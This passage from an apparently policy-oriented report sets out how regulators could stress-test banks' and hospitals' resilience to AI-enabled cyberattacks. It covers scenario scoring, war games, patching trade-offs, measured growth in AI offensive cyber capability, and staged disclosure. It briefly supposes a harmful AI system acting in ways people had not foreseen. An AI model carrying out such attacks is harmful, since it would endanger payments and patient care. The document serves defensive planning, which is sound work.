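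In each round, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency adds the results to a running estimate of the total risk. For example, an event with a 2 per cent annual chance that would cost £5 billion adds £100 million to the expected annual loss. The agency then publishes the results and commissions the next story.

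This figure also measures what an analyst misses by not speculating. Let *λ* be the expected number of such events a year, *ξ* the average loss from each, and *π* the chance that the analyst would have thought of the event anyway. The analyst then underestimates annual losses by an average of (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*. For the £5 billion event, an analyst with a one in four chance of thinking of it leaves out an average of £75 million a year.

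Keeping writers and underwriters separate matters because people who have spent weeks on a disaster story may come to find it likely. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can more easily call it nearly impossible. This works only if the underwriters are more sceptical than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues show that if both groups are equally anxious, one exaggerated estimate could make a regulator delay or ban a technology.

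The mathematics supports the method less than it seems to. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the true risk, which nobody knows. They allow for mistakes by the underwriters but assume that these cancel out on average. Suppose the true expected loss from the £5 billion event is £10 million a year, so the underwriters' estimate of £100 million is ten times too high. The analyst who counts only a quarter of that estimate, or £25 million, is then closer to the truth. Because the events are imaginary, the underwriters' estimates can't be corrected using actual claims.

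Adding up the estimates also works only if each story describes a different event. If five teams each write about the same cloud failure and the underwriters give each version a 2 per cent chance, the total may come to 10 per cent. The basic model treats disasters as independent over time, although Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one new exploit may set off a series of attacks. Writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble past cases. Publishing the stories could give criminals ideas, and an AI system trying to cause harm might do something that people had not imagined.

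Lawson criticises RAND's scenarios because vivid stories come to count as evidence, and the same objection can be made to a stress test. Putting a number on a story could make this worse, because £100 million a year looks like a measurement. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators against reacting to the worst imaginable outcome with the strictest possible rule. They accept that their idea is untested, and argue that the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it.

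For the payments test, two or three rounds would be worth running to find scenarios that the table leaves out, such as an attack that also corrupts the backups. The underwriters' probabilities are too uncertain to serve as a pass mark. The reverse stress test and the experts' estimates would be a better basis for setting severity. In this example, the system starts to fail when attackers need less than four days, and the experts' middle guess is two days, so the regulators could use four days as the milder scenario and two days as the severe one.

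### Running the test

The banks now replace the regulators' rough figures with their own. Each calculates how many payments would be late in each scenario and what outside help it would need. The regulators then add up the answers and look for plans that cannot all work at once, such as six banks each expecting the supplier's engineers within an hour.

In a second round, the regulators tell the banks about these conflicts and ask what they would do differently. Some of the four unaffected banks might cut their links to the other six, which would delay more payments than the attack did. The Bank of England found similar conflicts in its two-round market exercise, where fund managers were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make.

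The results then become the basis of a war game for senior managers from the banks, the supplier and the regulators. The players receive alarms and incomplete reports, as they would in a real attack, and the controllers feed the players' decisions into the same calculation to determine what happens next. The players might have to decide whether to install the patch on the second day, before the banks have finished testing it. Suppose they install it, and it stops the attack but crashes one bank's system. One bank is then down instead of six, so the players may conclude that banks should always patch early.

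That would be a mistake if attacks are rare. If criminals use only one such flaw in 50, and each rushed patch crashes one bank, rushing all 50 patches would cause 50 outages to prevent six. The players need a way to tell which flaws are urgent, and the game should make them choose between several flaws at once.

The regulators next check the figures that most affect the result, such as the ten-hour recovery time. They could ask three randomly chosen banks to restore their payments databases on an isolated copy of the system while an observer times them. If recovery takes 16 hours, every bank the attackers hit will exceed the 14-hour limit. The system then fails if attackers need less than seven days, rather than less than four. The regulators should also ask the supplier to show that it has the engineers it promised, and have banks send test payments through one another's systems to check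 that rerouting works.

After the banks have fixed the problems, the regulators should run the same scenario again to see whether the banks have improved. They should run a new scenario alongside it to check that the banks haven't only learned to pass the old one.

### When the AI changes during the test

A full test could easily take 15 months, as the Bank of England's first cyber stress test did. At the doubling rate that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow about ninefold in that time. AISI's November 2025 estimate, a doubling every eight months, implies less than fourfold growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, which implies about sixfold growth.

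Specialists disagree about whether recent progress was surprising. Meserole (2026), who heads an industry-supported body, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that the models of early 2026 were in line with long-term trends. Meserole cited a forecast that scores on a software test would reach 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models at the start of the year scored around 80 per cent, and Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93 per cent. AISI's measure, however, showed a jump. A score that cannot exceed 100 per cent shows jumps poorly, but AISI's estimates for long tasks are also limited, because they depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

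The designer can deal with this by keeping every row of the table. If new evidence suggests that attackers need three days instead of six, the regulators can read off the new result without starting again. They could review the evidence every three months, while the slower work of timing recoveries continues. However, banks have to run five versions of the scenario, and a board can ignore a table more easily than a single verdict. The regulators should therefore announce beforehand which row counts, and change it only at a review.

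Versions of a model that share a name can also differ in ability. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, but a later version completed it in three of ten attempts. A scenario in which criminals have "a model like Mythos" could therefore refer to either level of ability.

The strongest models may not be public when the test begins. AISI can test some of them before release, but it may be unable to share the details with ten banks. It could give the regulators a single judgement, such as whether an unreleased model would bring the attackers' time below four days. The banks would have to accept a judgement they could not check, and they might object if it led to expensive work. Alternatively, the test could add a safety margin by using the next row down, which needs no secret information but may be too harsh or too mild.

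Open-weight models create a more lasting problem because their developers cannot withdraw them. The scenario should therefore not end when the banks recover. After a 20-hour outage, a bank in this example needs a little over four days from the start of the attack to clear its backlog. If attackers return with a new flaw every three days, it never catches up. Testing this requires an exercise lasting several weeks, which is expensive, and the most senior managers won't attend all of it. But they could not work through every night of a real crisis either, so it would be useful to see how their deputies manage.

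The lag between closed and open-weight models can also serve as a timetable. When AISI reports that a closed model has solved a harder test network, the banks could have four months to check their defences against that level of attack. If open-weight models take longer than that to catch up, the banks will have spent money on the checks earlier than they needed to.

### Fast attacks and secret findings

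An IMF note on AI and cyber risk warns that machine-speed attacks and defences can outpace human response. In the payments test, an attack might spread from one bank to the next before a crisis committee can meet. The exercise should therefore run its first hour in real time, with one or two of the usual decision-makers unreachable. It should also test rules that let staff or software act without waiting, based on thresholds agreed in advance, as officials in RAND's European exercise recommended.

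Such rules will sometimes respond to false alarms. Suppose a rule disconnects a bank for two hours whenever its monitoring detects a certain pattern, and this prevents one 30-hour outage a year. If the rule triggers ten times a year, the bank is offline for 20 hours instead of 30, but if it triggers 20 times, the bank is offline for 40. The regulators can estimate how often the rule would trigger by running it on a year of old monitoring records. They should also check what would happen if all ten banks used the same rule, since a single false alarm might then stop the whole system.

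Attackers could use the findings, especially the name of a component that six banks share. Bailey has told Parliament that some information about individual firms' preparedness is confidential for supervisory reasons. But keeping all the findings secret would leave banks outside the test unable to prepare, as happened to care homes after Exercise Cygnus.

A reasonable compromise would be to release the findings in stages. Each bank would receive its own results immediately, and the supplier would learn that its component was a weak point. Six months later, the regulators would publish the number of banks that had exceeded the limit, without naming the component. They should set the publication date before the test, so that embarrassing results do not lead them to postpone it. But outsiders would have to take the figures on trust unless an independent reviewer with security clearance could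 examine the details. Six months may also be too short for some repairs, in which case criminals would learn from the published figures that the system had recently been weak and might still be.

### Changing the test for a hospital network

The same steps would work for a network of ten hospitals, but the limit would be much stricter, because a bank can make a late payment the next day while a hospital may be unable to undo the harm from a late stroke treatment. The service might be emergency care, with a tolerance set in minutes or hours and a measure of harm to patients instead of a count of delays. Suppose each hospital receives 100 ambulances a day and can handle 120. If one hospital closes its emergency department, the other nine have room for 180 more ambulances and need to take only 100. If two close, the other eight have room for 160 and need to take 200, so the network fails. Patching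 may take longer than at a bank, because a hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer of a scanner or an infusion pump to approve a change. Meserole also expects automation to make small and under-resourced organisations, including those in health care, worth attacking when they previously were not. The decision exercise would need doctors and ambulance controllers as well as managers, and should include altered test results as well as missing ones. The live checks would have to be gentler. A hospital could restore its records on an isolated copy and have one ward work on paper for a few hours with extra staff present, but it could not responsibly shut down its emergency department for a test.
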